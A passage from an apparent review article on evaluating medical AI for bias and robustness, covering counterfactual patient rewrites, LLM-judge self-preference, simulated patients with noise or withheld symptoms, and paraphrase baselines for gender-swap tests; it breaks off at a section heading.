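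Suppose 10 of 100 rewritten patients are unusual in this way, and AMIE correctly diagnoses half of them and 84% of the other 90. Its accuracy on all 100 would be 80.6%, 3.4 points lower than on the original patients. If the filter removes eight of the unusual ten, accuracy on the remaining 92 is 83.3% and the drop shrinks to 0.7 points, so AMIE looks fairer even though it hasn't changed. Saab and colleagues don't name the model that did the filtering. If it was also a Gemini model, it is more likely to have shared AMIE's assumptions about who gets which disease. Doctors could check the rejected scenarios and put back those that describe a possible patient.

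A filter can also pass rewrites that it should reject. In *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure in consumer health AI*, Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026) had a language model retell 60 medical vignettes in a patient's own words and instructed it not to add or remove any facts. A doctor compared each version with its source and judged that eight of the 60 altered the content or the urgency. Four softened signs of urgency, and two weakened the link in time between symptoms and test results. If AMIE's reworded histories contained similar errors, the correct advice may have changed in some of them, and an identical score would be harder to interpret.

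Another weakness of the filter involves the pictures, which the rewriting may have left unchanged. As Saab and colleagues describe it, the filter compared the patient with the disease, so it could have passed a scenario in which the patient's stated race didn't match the skin in the photograph. Unchanged photographs would also make it easier for AMIE's scores to stay stable, because where AMIE relies heavily on the picture, changing a word in the patient's profile doesn't change the most informative evidence.

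Changing a patient's sex but keeping the same blood report could change the medical facts. For example, a haemoglobin level of 12.5 g/dL counts as anaemia in a man but is normal in a woman. Saab and colleagues could settle these questions by releasing some rewritten scenarios with their pictures and documents.

### One model in three roles

Gemini 2.0 Flash wrote the scenarios, ran AMIE and rated the consultations. As the rater, it might favour text it had generated or miss mistakes it would have made itself.

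The evidence for favouritism is fairly strong. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues, 2026), eight language models, two of them from the Gemini family, played the doctor in 200 simulated consultations. Each model then ranked all eight versions of each consultation without being told which model had produced which. For each version, the team compared the rank given by the model that produced it with the average rank given by the other seven. Because all eight models ranked the same text, a model would not appear biased just because its consultations were better.

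On average, the models ranked their own consultations 0.5 to 0.6 places higher than the other models did, depending on how much of the conversation they saw. For both Gemini models the figure was about 0.75. The average rose to 1.22 places when the models ranked written answers to 620 questions from practising doctors. Telling them who had written each answer made almost no difference, so they were probably responding to style or reasoning. Ansari and colleagues had not yet completed their comparison with physicians, so it is not yet clear whether a model's own ranking or the other models' ranking was closer to a doctor's. The results for whole families are also hard to separate from those for individual models. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) avoids that problem by never letting a model rate its own output, and notes that simple comparisons can confuse favouritism with a real difference in quality.

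Favouritism probably distorts the AMIE test less than one might expect, because a constant bias cancels out when AMIE is compared with itself. Bias still matters if it varies with the patient, which could happen if longer replies earn higher ratings. In Ansari and colleagues' longest conversations, a doubling in the length of the doctor's replies was associated with a rank 2.7 places higher out of eight. They also cite an experiment in which long answers scored well even when paired with unrelated questions. If a talkative patient draws longer replies from AMIE, a higher rating for length could conceal worse questioning.

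Shared blind spots are harder to study. Suppose AMIE never asks an agitated patient about fever. A rater built on the same model may also give the question no weight and deduct nothing for the omission. The most relevant evidence comes from Fraile Navarro and colleagues, who used two language models from other companies to classify the urgency of written medical advice. The models' classifications differed on 11.5% of answers. A doctor then classified a sample of mostly difficult answers and agreed with both models on only 4 of 23. But when the team reviewed 15 disputed answers, considering only what the advice literally recommended, the doctor agreed with at least one model every time. Most of the remaining disagreement was about which level of urgency was right. This suggests that such raters can usually identify what a consultation recommends, but it is weaker evidence that they can detect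 what a doctor failed to ask.

Saab and colleagues' auto-rater agreed with specialists about as well as the specialists agreed with each other, so its scores are not arbitrary. However, the consultations in that check came from a study that compared AMIE with physicians. If the check included both, some of the agreement may reflect differences between AMIE and the physicians, which are probably easier to judge than differences between two AMIE consultations about slightly different versions of one patient.

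Top-k accuracy gives a rater little room for favouritism, but even unbiased mistakes would make a real difference between sets look smaller. If the rater wrongly marks 7% of correct diagnoses as incorrect and 7% of incorrect ones as correct, a true 5-point drop looks like 4.3 points. Detecting it would then take about 1,100 consultations per set instead of 665.

Having the same model write the scenarios may also have made them easier. Gemini generated the symptoms for the ECG cases, so those patients probably describe their illness much as Gemini would predict, and there is no reason to expect real patients to do the same. A set of histories written by doctors or taken from real patients would help, but a rater from another company would not fix this problem.

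### ChatGPT Health: another null result for race and sex

A better-documented test of a different system illustrates several of these points. In *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues (2026) tested a consumer health service that OpenAI had launched in January 2026. They wrote two versions of each of 30 scenarios, one with objective data such as vital signs and laboratory results and one without. They then produced 16 variants of each version by combining four features: whether the patient was a man or a woman, whether the patient was black or of unstated race (which the team treated as white), whether the patient faced a barrier to care, and whether the scenario included an "anchoring" remark. Mount Sinai's *Research Identifies Blind Spots in AI Medical Triage* gives lack of insurance or transport as examples of barriers,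 and someone playing down the symptoms as an example of anchoring.

ChatGPT Health had to answer each of the resulting 960 prompts with one of four letters: A (monitor at home), B (see a doctor in the next few weeks), C (see a doctor within 24–48 hours) or D (go to the emergency department now). Three doctors had decided the correct answers beforehand. Half of the cases were clear, with one correct answer, and the other half were borderline, with two acceptable answers.

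The table gives the share of clear urgent cases in which the advice was not urgent enough, and the share of borderline cases in which the advice shifted. Each pair of percentages shows the result without the feature first, then with it. The brackets contain 95% confidence intervals for the odds ratio.

| Feature | Too little urgency, clear cases | Odds ratio | Shifted advice, borderline cases | Odds ratio |
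|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black patient | 14.3% → 17.0% | 1.96 (0.51–7.53) | 9.6% → 7.1% | 0.61 (0.27–1.36) |
| Woman | 14.3% → 17.0% | 1.96 (0.51–7.53) | 7.5% → 9.2% | 1.38 (0.63–3.06) |
| Barrier to care | 17.0% → 14.3% | 0.51 (0.13–1.95) | 7.1% → 9.6% | 1.63 (0.73–3.64) |
| Anchoring remark | 17.9% → 13.4% | 0.31 (0.07–1.30) | 3.3% → 13.3% | 11.69 (3.74–36.57) |

Neither race nor sex had a significant effect, but the intervals are very wide. The one for race in clear cases runs from about half the odds of dangerously relaxed advice to more than seven times the odds. The difference behind it is three responses, 19 of 112 against 16 of 112. (The odds ratio is larger than those counts suggest because it compares variants of the same case, and in most cases the answer hardly varied.)

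In its reply to the journal's reviewers, the team attributed the wide interval to "sparse events rather than demonstrated equity". Yet the revised discussion quoted in the same document described ChatGPT Health as "showing resistance to sociodemographic biases". Saab and colleagues also drew a reassuring conclusion from a null result with AMIE.

The 960 prompts are also weaker evidence than they sound. Of the 35 responses with too little urgency in clear cases, 33 came from two conditions, an asthma attack and diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous complication of diabetes. Advice for the asthma attack was not urgent enough in 28 of 32 variants, which left little room for race to make it worse. One reviewer objected that the system "isn't truly being stress tested 960 times" if most of the variations have no effect on its output. That is a little too harsh, since an unchanged answer is the desired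 result in an invariance test. But 64 variants of two emergencies cannot show how race affects the advice in other emergencies.

The test did detect some effects. Anchoring remarks roughly quadrupled the share of shifted answers in borderline cases, from 8 to 32 of 240, and slightly more than half of all the shifts were towards less urgent care. Objective data raised accuracy in clear cases from 54.6% to 77.9%, mostly by preventing unnecessary alarm about minor complaints, although accuracy in the two emergency conditions was lower with the data than without. The null findings are somewhat more informative because the method can detect a large effect. AMIE's rewriting test had no comparable positive control, meaning a change that ought to move the scores. The closest is the separate experiment in which removing the controlling program lowered AMIE's accuracy.

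The answer format can matter more than any of these features. Fraile Navarro and colleagues gave six other models the four emergency vignettes in their reference form. With the original prompt, 17% of the answers were not urgent enough. With a patient-style version, 50% of the prose answers were not urgent enough, compared with 21% when the models had to answer the same message with a single letter. Every prose answer counted as a failure recommended seeing a doctor within 24–48 hours, and many told the patient to go to the emergency department if certain signs appeared. In an earlier experiment with a different asthma case, GPT-5.2 recommended emergency care in 4 of 25 single-letter answers and in all 25 prose answers.

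Stability also differed between models. Fraile Navarro and colleagues tested two models on all 16 variants of the asthma and ketoacidosis cases without objective data. GPT-5.2 recommended emergency care every time. Claude Opus 4.6 did so in 7 of 16 asthma variants and 9 of 16 ketoacidosis variants, and anchoring remarks seemed to account for much of the variation. The six-model comparison of answer formats used only the reference patient, so it could not show whether race or sex affects advice more in prose answers than in single-letter answers.

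## Simulated patients who forget, withhold or struggle with language

The personalities in the AMIE test changed how patients talked, but the patients still answered truthfully and could recall every fact. Real patients forget when an illness started, lack the words for what hurts, or hide an embarrassing symptom. Several research groups have built simulated patients that behave this way, and AI doctors generally diagnose them less accurately. Whether this conflicts with AMIE's stable scores depends largely on whether the AI doctor gets the same facts in different words or never gets some of them.

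### Personas for an emergency department

In *PatientSim*, Kyung, Chung and colleagues (2025) built a patient agent for testing AI doctors and training students. They drew 170 patient profiles from MIMIC, a large collection of anonymised hospital records. Each profile has 24 items, including symptoms, medical history and lifestyle, and each patient has one of five diseases: heart attack, pneumonia, urinary tract infection, blocked intestine or stroke. They chose diseases that doctors can tell apart by conversation alone. Angina, for instance, would not have worked, because without tests it is too hard to distinguish from a heart attack.

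The team considered the Big Five, which Google used for AMIE's personalities, but thought its traits were too broad and affected a consultation too indirectly. For the personality axis, they instead chose six ways of behaving that a doctor would notice at once: neutral, impatient, overanxious, distrustful, overly positive and verbose. The other three axes are language proficiency (basic, intermediate or advanced), recall of medical history (high or low) and confusion (normal or high). Personality, language and recall give 6 × 3 × 2 = 36 combinations, and a single highly confused patient brings the total to 37. That patient has only one version, with a neutral personality, intermediate language and high recall, because confusion is hard to distinguish from impatience or a poor memory.

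Four clinicians each talked to 27 of these patients, 108 dialogues in all, and rated them from 1 to 4 on six criteria, including whether the patient matched the assigned persona and whether a real emergency patient would communicate like that. The average rating was 3.89. But the clinicians knew which persona each patient was supposed to have, so the rating mainly shows that the agent follows its instructions, and is weaker evidence that real patients forget or get confused in the same way.

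### Six kinds of noise

*VeriSim* (Mansouri, Marvania and colleagues, 2026) tests the doctor, whereas Kyung and colleagues tested the simulated patient. It defines "noise" as anything in a patient's communication that hinders diagnosis, and distinguishes six kinds, each graded from 0 (none) to 4 (extreme).

| Kind of noise | Patient at level 0 | Patient at level 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Memory | Gives exact dates and times | Mixes up the order of events or merges separate episodes |
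| Health literacy | Uses correct medical terms | Points vaguely and cannot say how severe a symptom is |
| Emotional state | Reports symptoms calmly | Exaggerates every symptom and expects the worst |
| Communication style | Answers the question | Keeps changing the subject |
| Social and cultural barriers | Discloses everything at once | Denies stigmatised behaviour, such as drinking, until gently pressed |
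| Cognitive processing | Is open to any diagnosis | Insists on a self-diagnosis and dismisses other evidence |

Some of the 300 cases came from real emergency records and the rest from a synthetic dataset. Each noisy patient had two kinds of noise at levels 1 to 3. Seven open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, played the doctor. They asked one question at a time, then named a single diagnosis. In the table, the number in each model's name is its size in billions of parameters.

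| Model | Accuracy, clean | Accuracy, noisy | Fall in percentage points | Relative fall | Extra turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-72B | 84.5% | 69.2% | 15.3 | 18% | 34.5% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 82.1% | 65.5% | 16.6 | 20% | 35.3% |
| Meditron-70B (medical) | 78.4% | 62.8% | 15.6 | 20% | 35.2% |
| OpenBioLLM-70B (medical) | 79.2% | 63.1% | 16.1 | 20% | 36.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 61.8% | 40.2% | 21.6 | 35% | 48.8% |
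| BioMistral-7B (medical) | 64.2% | 41.8% | 22.4 | 35% | 50.0% |
| Mistral-7B | 58.0% | 33.5% | 24.5 | 42% | 55.1% |

Accuracy fell by 15 to 25 percentage points, which means the models lost between 18% and 42% of their correct diagnoses. Even the best model was wrong about twice as often with noisy patients (30.8% of cases) as with clean ones (15.5%). Mansouri and colleagues report that accuracy fell 1.4 times as much in the small models as in the large ones, measured in percentage points. Because the small models had fewer correct diagnoses to lose, their relative loss was nearly twice as large, averaging 37% against 20%. A comparison of BioMistral with Mistral suggests that extra medical training barely helped.

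Qwen-2.5-72B also lost more points when the rewrite was more severe. It lost 9.7 points with one kind of noise per patient instead of two, and 18.0 points with three.

The effects are large, but the clean patients were unusually easy, so part of the fall is the difference between a textbook patient and an ordinary one. One clean patient says his pain began exactly three days ago, on Tuesday at around 8 in the morning, right after breakfast. Few people talk like that, and AMIE's patients wrote short, casual messages even before any rewriting.

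Not every error would have harmed the patient. In one published dialogue, a 54-year-old woman with chest pain and palpitations is having a panic attack but insists that it is a heart attack. The AI doctor orders an ECG and blood tests for heart damage, and says that severe anxiety can cause similar symptoms. This was scored as a wrong diagnosis. Most doctors would have ordered the same tests, so a score for allocation might have been much higher than the score for accuracy.

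### A symptom that comes out only if the doctor asks

Another of their dialogues shows how a fact can be lost. The patient is a 21-year-old man in the first stage of HIV infection. He has had fevers, night sweats, weight loss, swollen lymph nodes, nausea and diarrhoea, and has sores in his mouth and on his genitals. He is panicking (emotional state, level 4) and ashamed (social and cultural barriers, level 3).

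Like all the patients in the study, he is not supposed to volunteer symptoms, so he does not mention his genital sores at first. The AI doctor asks about his headache, his fever, lumps and nausea. He answers each question and keeps asking whether he is dying. When the doctor asks about sores or rashes on his body, he describes the sores in his mouth, starts to say that there might be others, calls it embarrassing and asks to change the subject. In its next reply, the AI doctor suggests infectious mononucleosis (glandular fever) and orders blood tests.

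The patient withheld a symptom, but the doctor also stopped too soon. A patient at this level admits such things after some sympathetic questioning, and the conversation had used only 14 of a possible 40 turns. The doctor could have asked whether the man had sores anywhere else, or asked about his sex life, which it never did. It might also have considered HIV without the missing symptom, since early HIV and mononucleosis are notoriously alike.

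A little arithmetic shows how much a withheld fact can matter. Suppose a case turns on one fact, which comes out in a share $h$ of consultations. The system is right with probability $a_1$ if it learns the fact and $a_0$ if it doesn't, so

$$\text{accuracy} = h\,a_1 + (1 - h)\,a_0$$

Restyling a patient's words can lower $a_1$, the system's accuracy when the patient discloses the key fact, because the system may not recognise "my sugar" as diabetes. Withholding lowers $h$, the share of patients who disclose the fact. If $a_1$ is 90% and $a_0$, the accuracy without the fact, is 40%, reducing $h$ from 95% to 55% lowers overall accuracy from 87.5% to 67.5%, even though the system reasons as well as before. If one more question gets the fact from half the patients who withheld it, accuracy rises to about 79%.

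Mansouri and colleagues write that their method substantially preserves each patient's medical record, and in one sense it does. A language model compares every reply with the record and sends back any that contains an invented fact, such as a diabetes pill for a patient without diabetes. A physician and a nurse read 300 of the conversations and found no invented symptoms or contradictions in 93.3% of them. Even if all of the other 6.7% had changed a correct diagnosis to a wrong one, that would explain less than half of the smallest fall in the table. But the check lets a patient leave out a symptom if the omission fits the assigned noise, so the doctor may learn much less of the record even though the record itself is unchanged.

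The team's analysis of the failed diagnoses suggests both mechanisms contributed. In 43.6% of the failures, rambling or anxious replies misled the model. In 38.2%, it failed to clarify an everyday expression. In the remaining 18.2%, it settled on a diagnosis before it had enough information, particularly with patients who were withholding something.

### Education, language and occupation

In *MedRoundsQA*, Mohamed, Heakl and colleagues (2026) varied characteristics more closely tied to social position. They converted 1,387 diagnostic exam cases into structured records, which three resident physicians corrected by hand. A patient agent then played the same record with different levels of education and English, emotional states and occupations, while fifteen language models took turns as the doctor.

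Education had the largest effect. Accuracy rose almost steadily over six levels of education and was about 7 to 8 percentage points higher for patients with medical training than for those who could not read. Broken English lowered accuracy substantially, more than a non-native accent in writing did. The models also did worse with manual workers than with professionals. Whether the patient was anxious, calm or frustrated made only a modest difference that varied by model.

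Mohamed and colleagues kept the clinical record fixed and attribute the gaps to communication style, but the personas probably affected how much of the record came out. Patients with little schooling spoke in short sentences, while those with medical training gave five to eight sentences at a time. In the sample reply for the lowest level, the patient has had "this pain" for a while and can't say when it started. The sample for the highest level gives the location, the severity, the spread to the right shoulder, the vomiting and the fever, then suggests it might be acute cholecystitis. A separate rule forbade all patients to draw medical conclusions, so it is hard to know how often they did. To isolate style, a tester would have to give every persona the same number of facts per reply.

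If people with less education do give doctors less detail, an AI doctor that doesn't make up for it will serve them worse. Tests that only change the stated race or sex of an articulate patient could not reveal this unfairness.

The models were also poor at drawing out facts from patients in general. In dialogues of up to 20 turns, they elicited only 10% to 37% of the information in the record, and they often stopped before the limit. GPT-4o was right in 67.5% of cases when it could read the whole record and in 31.6% when it had to ask questions. Across all fifteen models, accuracy fell by 13 to 39 percentage points. On 60 difficult cases with the same simulated patient, three resident physicians averaged 48% correct in about seven turns, while five AI models averaged 27% in about twelve. The models could therefore have obtained enough information to do considerably better.

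More questions alone did not fix the problem. Accuracy levelled off after 6 to 12 turns, although the questions stayed relevant. Won, Kook and Jo (2026), in *Think Like a Doctor*, tried to improve the choice of question. Their system first picks a few likely diseases, then consults a knowledge graph, here a network linking 338 diseases to their symptoms, causes and risk factors, to find questions that would separate them. They tested it on 275 patients played by an adapted version of PatientSim:

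| System | Correct diagnosis ranked first | Correct diagnosis in first four | Average turns |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini alone | 14.2% | 21.8% | 7.5 |
| GPT-4.1-mini with the graph and a model that proposes diseases | 24.3% | 38.3% | 14.1 |
| Small model trained to use both | 25.0% | 41.8% | 6.9 |

(A few patients had two diagnoses, and the percentages are averages of the share found.)

The graph improved the first-four score for every kind of persona. The trained model's advantage over GPT-4.1-mini alone grew as the patient's language proficiency fell, and the model remained competitive when patients were distrustful or overanxious. There were too few highly confused patients to say much about them. Won and colleagues conclude that the graph makes diagnosis robust to difficult patients. The graph clearly helps, but patients with poor English may still have received worse diagnoses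 than everyone else, because the growing advantage is only relative to a weak baseline. The system is also robust only in a limited sense, since it ranks the right disease first in a quarter of cases.

### Why AMIE's scores could stay the same

These results conflict with AMIE's less than they first seem to. The patient personalities varied in AMIE's tests are closest to the emotional states in MedRoundsQA, which also had a modest effect. The larger losses in MedRoundsQA came from poor language skills, little education, and combinations of barriers such as panic and shame, none of which Saab and colleagues report testing. Their small changes to the patient's history replaced one usable timeline with another, whereas a patient with severe memory noise may give no usable timeline.

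AMIE's controlling program also prompts it to keep asking about gaps in the history, while the AI doctors in MedRoundsQA had little more than a prompt advising them how to take one. A stronger model alone would probably not have been enough, since Gemini 2.5 Flash, which is newer than AMIE's model, scored 65.8% with the full record but only 26.7% in dialogue. AMIE's photographs and ECGs may also have helped, since a patient's memory or English does not affect them.

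AMIE may also have lost some accuracy without the test detecting it. The test could easily miss a gap as small as the 7 or 8 points between the most and least educated patients, especially in an average over all patients. Running AMIE with PatientSim or VeriSim patients, with and without its controlling program, would be a good way to find out which explanation is right.

### How realistic are the patients?

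If the simulated patients are more difficult than real ones, the measured drops in accuracy are larger than they would be with real patients. A physician and a nurse rated the realism of VeriSim's patients at about 4 out of 5. The score fell to 3.7 when patients had three kinds of noise, because so many problems in one short reply began to sound unnatural.

Won and colleagues had the opposite concern. They thought PatientSim's patients gave too much useful detail, so they made them vaguer about where a symptom was, what it felt like, when it began, how long it lasted and what made it better or worse. Three physicians compared single replies from the two versions without knowing which was which. They found the vaguer patient more realistic in 46.3% of cases and the original in 24.4%, and rated the rest as comparable, but they agreed with each other hardly more than chance would predict. In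 complete dialogues, physicians also noticed patients who suddenly revealed a symptom late in the conversation or offered their own theory of the cause.

Some of the findings also depend on what the testers believe about patients. In MedRoundsQA, better-educated patients give fuller, more precise histories. Won and colleagues interviewed physicians and then let their most fluent simulated patients diagnose themselves instead of describing their symptoms in detail. An AI doctor might therefore do better with educated patients in the first simulation and worse in the second. MedRoundsQA also prompts simulated manual workers to play down symptoms that don't interfere with work. If a model then diagnoses manual workers less accurately, the prompt may be part of the reason. Research on real patients would be needed to show whether manual workers behave this way.

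Language models also add assumptions that aren't in the prompt. *AI Patient Simulators Train Doctors on Biased Stereotypes* (Yesil, 2026) summarises an audit preprinted that September. The researchers had a model write and play patients in a consultation about drugs that prevent HIV infection. They varied six demographic factors in 216 combinations and ran 4,320 conversations. Anal sex came up in 100% of the gay men's cases, 83% of the bisexual men's and 3% of the heterosexual men's. Anal sex is more common among gay men, but plenty of heterosexual men have it and some gay men don't. Together, the six factors explained 32% of the variation in the patients' overall sexual risk.

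Judging how far such patterns exaggerate reality requires data on real people. For mental health, *PsychBench* (Keough, 2026) compared 28,800 simulated patients from four models with two large American surveys. Keough describes the population-level accuracy of simulated patients as largely untested.

In the audit, the model gave women higher alcohol use than men when it wrote the scenarios, but portrayed the women as drinking less when it played the patients. The two biases cancelled out, so someone who checked only the finished conversations would have missed both.

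Made-up answers could also spoil a rewriting test. Suppose a tester changes a patient from a man to a woman, and the AI doctor asks about alcohol, which the scenario doesn't mention. The patient agent makes up an answer for each version, and if the answers differ, the two versions are no longer a counterfactual pair. Mohamed and colleagues reduced this risk by telling their patient agents to say they weren't sure about anything missing from the record. The drawback is that a patient may then say he isn't sure whether he drinks. A fuller scenario, with the same answers written out for both versions, would avoid this.

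## Changes of tone and gender in patients' messages, and the dispute over noise

When a simulated patient is panicking, ashamed and vague all at once, it is hard to tell which of these made the AI doctor miss the diagnosis. Researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) made much smaller changes. They altered only the gender, tone or typing in patients' written messages and found that language models often gave different advice. Another team has since argued that almost any rewording would have had a similar effect, which casts doubt on much of the evidence that medical AI reacts to a patient's gender.

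### Nine edits and three questions

In *The Medium is the Message*, Gourabathina, Gerych and colleagues (2025) started from about 200 cases. Some were Reddit posts asking doctors for advice, and the rest were invented messages from cancer patients, each with a summary of the patient's medical record. The team left out cases in which sex matters medically, such as ovarian or prostate cancer, and made nine edited versions of each remaining case. Llama-3-8B, a small open-weight model, produced four of these by swapping the patient's gender, removing all signs of gender, making the patient sound unsure, or making the language more colourful. Simple text-processing rules produced the other five.

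Four models, including GPT-4, replied to every version three times. Llama-3-8B then recorded the answers to three questions about the allocation of care, rather than diagnosis: whether each reply recommended managing at home, whether it recommended a visit to a clinic or emergency department, and whether it recommended a resource such as a test or a referral.

To allow for random variation, the team also asked the original questions again and subtracted the share of answers that changed anyway. The table shows the remaining changes in percentage points.

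| Edit | Manage at home | Visit | Use a resource |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colourful language | 12.9 | 5.4 | 6.9 |
| Uncertain language | 9.8 | 1.8 | 1.5 |
| Gender swapped | 7.8 | 1.7 | 2.7 |
| Gender removed | 7.4 | 2.7 | 2.7 |
| Typos | 7.0 | 3.1 | 0.9 |
| Exclamation marks | 6.8 | 2.5 | 2.2 |
| Extra spaces | 6.4 | 0.9 | 0.3 |
| All lower case | 6.0 | 1.3 | 2.1 |
| All capitals | 5.4 | 2.1 | 1.0 |

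The 7.8 points for a gender swap are weak evidence of gender bias, because typos and extra spaces, which carry no information about gender, changed nearly as many answers about managing at home. Each of these figures has a margin of about 3 points, so the differences between them could be chance. Answers to the resource question support a gender effect slightly more, since the swap changed more of them than typos or spaces did.

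Many of the changes could have harmed patients. Averaged over the nine edits, the share of cases in which a model wrongly switched to recommending care at home rose by about 4 points. Overall accuracy did not fall, presumably because other answers improved. But in simulated conversations about exam-style cases, diagnostic accuracy fell by 7.4 points after a gender swap, 6.5 after typos and 9.1 after extra spaces.

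Gourabathina and colleagues write in their discussion that these disparities reflect "overall brittleness" rather than consistent effects of particular edits. That reading fits the table well. But the paper also presents its results as evidence of gender bias, and the team's next study focused more on gender.

### Medical students and models

A change in an AI's advice is less worrying if doctors would change theirs too. To check this, Gourabathina, Hao and colleagues (2025), in *The MedPerturb Dataset*, collected human answers to the same three questions. They made the two gender edits and the two tone edits to 100 messages. For the tone edits, Llama-3-8B added either hedges such as "kind of" and "maybe", or exclamations and intensifiers such as "wow" and "really". The team also turned 100 exam-style cases into conversations between two AI agents, then summarized those conversations. Including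 the originals, this gave 800 texts. The readers were 36 medical students, whom the paper calls clinicians. Three of them read each text, and none saw two versions of the same case.

The team measured stability by mutual information, which indicates how much one can learn about the answer to the edited text from the answer to the original:

$$\text{MI} = \sum_{a,b} P(a,b)\,\log\frac{P(a,b)}{P(a)\,P(b)}$$

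Here $a$ is the yes-or-no answer to the original and $b$ is the answer to the edited version. Mutual information was higher for the students than for the models on nearly every question and edit. Gourabathina and colleagues concluded that gender and tone affect models more than people.

Mutual information is a poor measure for this comparison because it also depends on how often the answer is yes. If a reader recommends a test for half of the patients and changes 10% of the answers after the edit, mutual information is 0.37 (using natural logarithms). A model that recommends a test for 99 patients out of 100 scores at most 0.06, even if it never changes an answer. The models in the study recommended resources for almost all patients and care at home for almost none, so their low scores may partly reflect lopsided answers.

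Among the students, by contrast, some of the apparent effect of an edit is just a difference between people. Different students read the original and edited versions, and students often disagreed about the same text.

When students read the AI-written summaries, they recommended care at home much more often and tests less often, while the models' recommendations stayed about the same. The summaries may have lost or played down clinical details, or models may be better than people at interpreting text written by models. Either way, human answers can change with format, so they are not a fixed standard for measuring a model's stability.

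### What else changes when the gender changes

*Compared to What?* (Yang, Levy and colleagues, 2026) raised a more basic objection to this kind of test. In one of the Reddit messages, a 28-year-old woman ("28F") asks why her arms sometimes hurt when she sneezes. To test whether gender affects the advice, a tester can change "28F" to "28M". This changes the patient's stated gender, but it also changes the text, and language models react to small differences in text even when the meaning is the same.

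The tester could have written "I'm a man" instead of "28M", and the model might have answered differently even though the patient's gender was the same. The effect of changing the gender therefore depends on how the gender is written. Researchers in causal inference call this a failure of treatment variation irrelevance, the assumption that every version of a treatment has the same effect. Comparing "28F" with "28M" mixes the effect of gender with the effect of the edit, and testing more patients does not separate them.

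A harmless paraphrase can serve as a useful baseline for a gender swap if the two edits are the same size. If the paraphrase changes the advice as often as the swap does, the swap provides no evidence of special sensitivity to gender. Yang and colleagues compare this control to a placebo.

The size of the edit affects how many answers change. Yang and colleagues had GPT-5.2 paraphrase messages without changing their meaning. Llama-3.1-8B changed 6% of its answers about managing at home when the paraphrase altered 5% of the text, and 14% when it altered 60%. Comparing gender edits with heavy paraphrases would therefore hide a real effect of gender, while comparing them with very light ones would make an ordinary effect of rewording look like bias.

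They therefore match each paraphrase to the size of the edit under test. A program counts the tokens (words or parts of words) that the edit inserts, deletes or replaces, and divides by the number of tokens in the original message. GPT-5.2 tries to write a paraphrase that changes the same share, to within half a percentage point. It gets up to 50 attempts, and the program reports the share after each one. If none succeeds, the team uses the closest one that doesn't exceed the target. In the message about sneezing, the gender swap changes one token out of 58, and the matching paraphrase changes "somewhat" to "fairly" in the description of an intense ache.

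Yang and colleagues first tried this on 919 diagnostic questions from MedQA, a collection of medical exam questions, leaving out those in which gender was relevant. They used two models from the DeepSeek-R1 family:

| Model | Answers changed by gender swap | Answers changed by paraphrase | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion parameters | 14.9% | 14.1% | 0.27 |
| 70 billion parameters | 7.4% | 6.0% | 0.04 |

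The paper's abstract gives only the result for the smaller model. Replacing a few neutral words changed that model's answers almost as often as swapping the patient's gender, so the 14.9% flip rate for the gender swap is weaker evidence of a reaction to gender than it seems on its own. The larger model changed its answers more often after the gender swap than after the paraphrase, by 1.4 points, or about 13 answers out of 919. The paraphrase baseline therefore accounts for most of the raw flip rate here, but not always all of it.

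### Flip rate and Jensen–Shannon divergence

If a model's probability of recommending a visit drops from 95% to 85%, it will usually still recommend the visit, and the flip rate records nothing. Yang and colleagues therefore also compare the probabilities themselves, using the Jensen–Shannon divergence (JSD). If $P_k$ and $Q_k$ are the probabilities of answer $k$ before and after the edit, and $M_k$ is the average of the two, then

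$$\text{JSD} = \frac{1}{2}\sum_k P_k \log_2\frac{P_k}{M_k} + \frac{1}{2}\sum_k Q_k \log_2\frac{Q_k}{M_k}$$

The result is 0 if the probabilities are identical and 1 if the model moves from complete certainty in one answer to complete certainty in another. The two measures can rank the same changes very differently:

| Probability of recommending a visit | Most likely answer changes? | JSD |
|---|---|---|
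| 95% → 85% | No | 0.021 |
| 51% → 49% | Yes | 0.0003 |
| 95% → 5% | Yes | 0.71 |

JSD can detect much smaller effects, especially when a model gives nearly everyone the same answer. In simulations by Yang and colleagues, it reliably found moderate effects that flip rate and mutual information almost always missed. But only flips matter to patients, who are no worse off if the model gives the same advice with slightly less confidence. JSD also requires the model's probabilities for a fixed set of answers. Some commercial developers do not provide these probabilities, and they mean little when the model writes a free-text reply.

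### MedPerturb with a baseline

Yang and colleagues then repeated the gender and tone part of the MedPerturb study on Llama-3.1-8B and Llama-3.1-70B. Four edits, three questions, five measures and two models gave 120 comparisons with the paraphrase baseline. Only five were statistically significant after correction for multiple testing, and none of these were among the 60 comparisons that tested gender edits. All five involved colourful language and the 8B model, which changed its answers about managing at home 17 percentage points more often after the colourful edit than after a paraphrase.

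They also compared the edits with the model's own random variation, as *The Medium is the Message* did. Against that control, 14 of the 24 combinations of edit, question and model showed an effect, including a gender swap on two questions with the larger model. Twelve of the 14 showed no significant effect against the paraphrase baseline. The two tests use different statistics, so the change of baseline may not account for the whole difference. Even so, asking the original question again is clearly too weak a control to isolate the effect of gender.

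Yang and colleagues checked whether their method was too strict by swapping the patient's gender and asking the models whether the patient was male. The answer changed in 87% of cases for the smaller model and 96% for the larger one, and every measure detected the effect. The method is therefore not completely insensitive, but it could still miss an effect on medical advice, which would probably be weaker than the effect on a question about gender.

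With only 100 messages, smaller effects could easily have gone unnoticed. If the swap and the paraphrase had different results in ten of the 100 cases, the difference between their flip rates would have a margin of error of about 6 percentage points. As with AMIE, the lack of a significant difference doesn't show that the two are equivalent.

The paraphrases may also have changed the meaning of the messages. A reader might take a "fairly" intense ache to be slightly worse than a "somewhat" intense one. If some paraphrases altered the clinical picture, the baseline is too high and real effects of gender are harder to detect. Yang and colleagues acknowledge this, and did not have doctors check the paraphrases.

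The paraphrases often failed to match the tone edits because Llama-3-8B had rewritten the messages so heavily. The typical colourful version changed more than half of the tokens. For the message about sneezing, Llama-3-8B made 222 token changes to a text of 58 tokens, and GPT-5.2 could not write a matching paraphrase. The paraphrases fell short in such cases, which may have exaggerated the effect of colourful language, although at least half of the paraphrases came very close to their targets. The gender results don't have this problem, since 98% of those paraphrases were within the half-point limit.

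### The same number of changes in one direction

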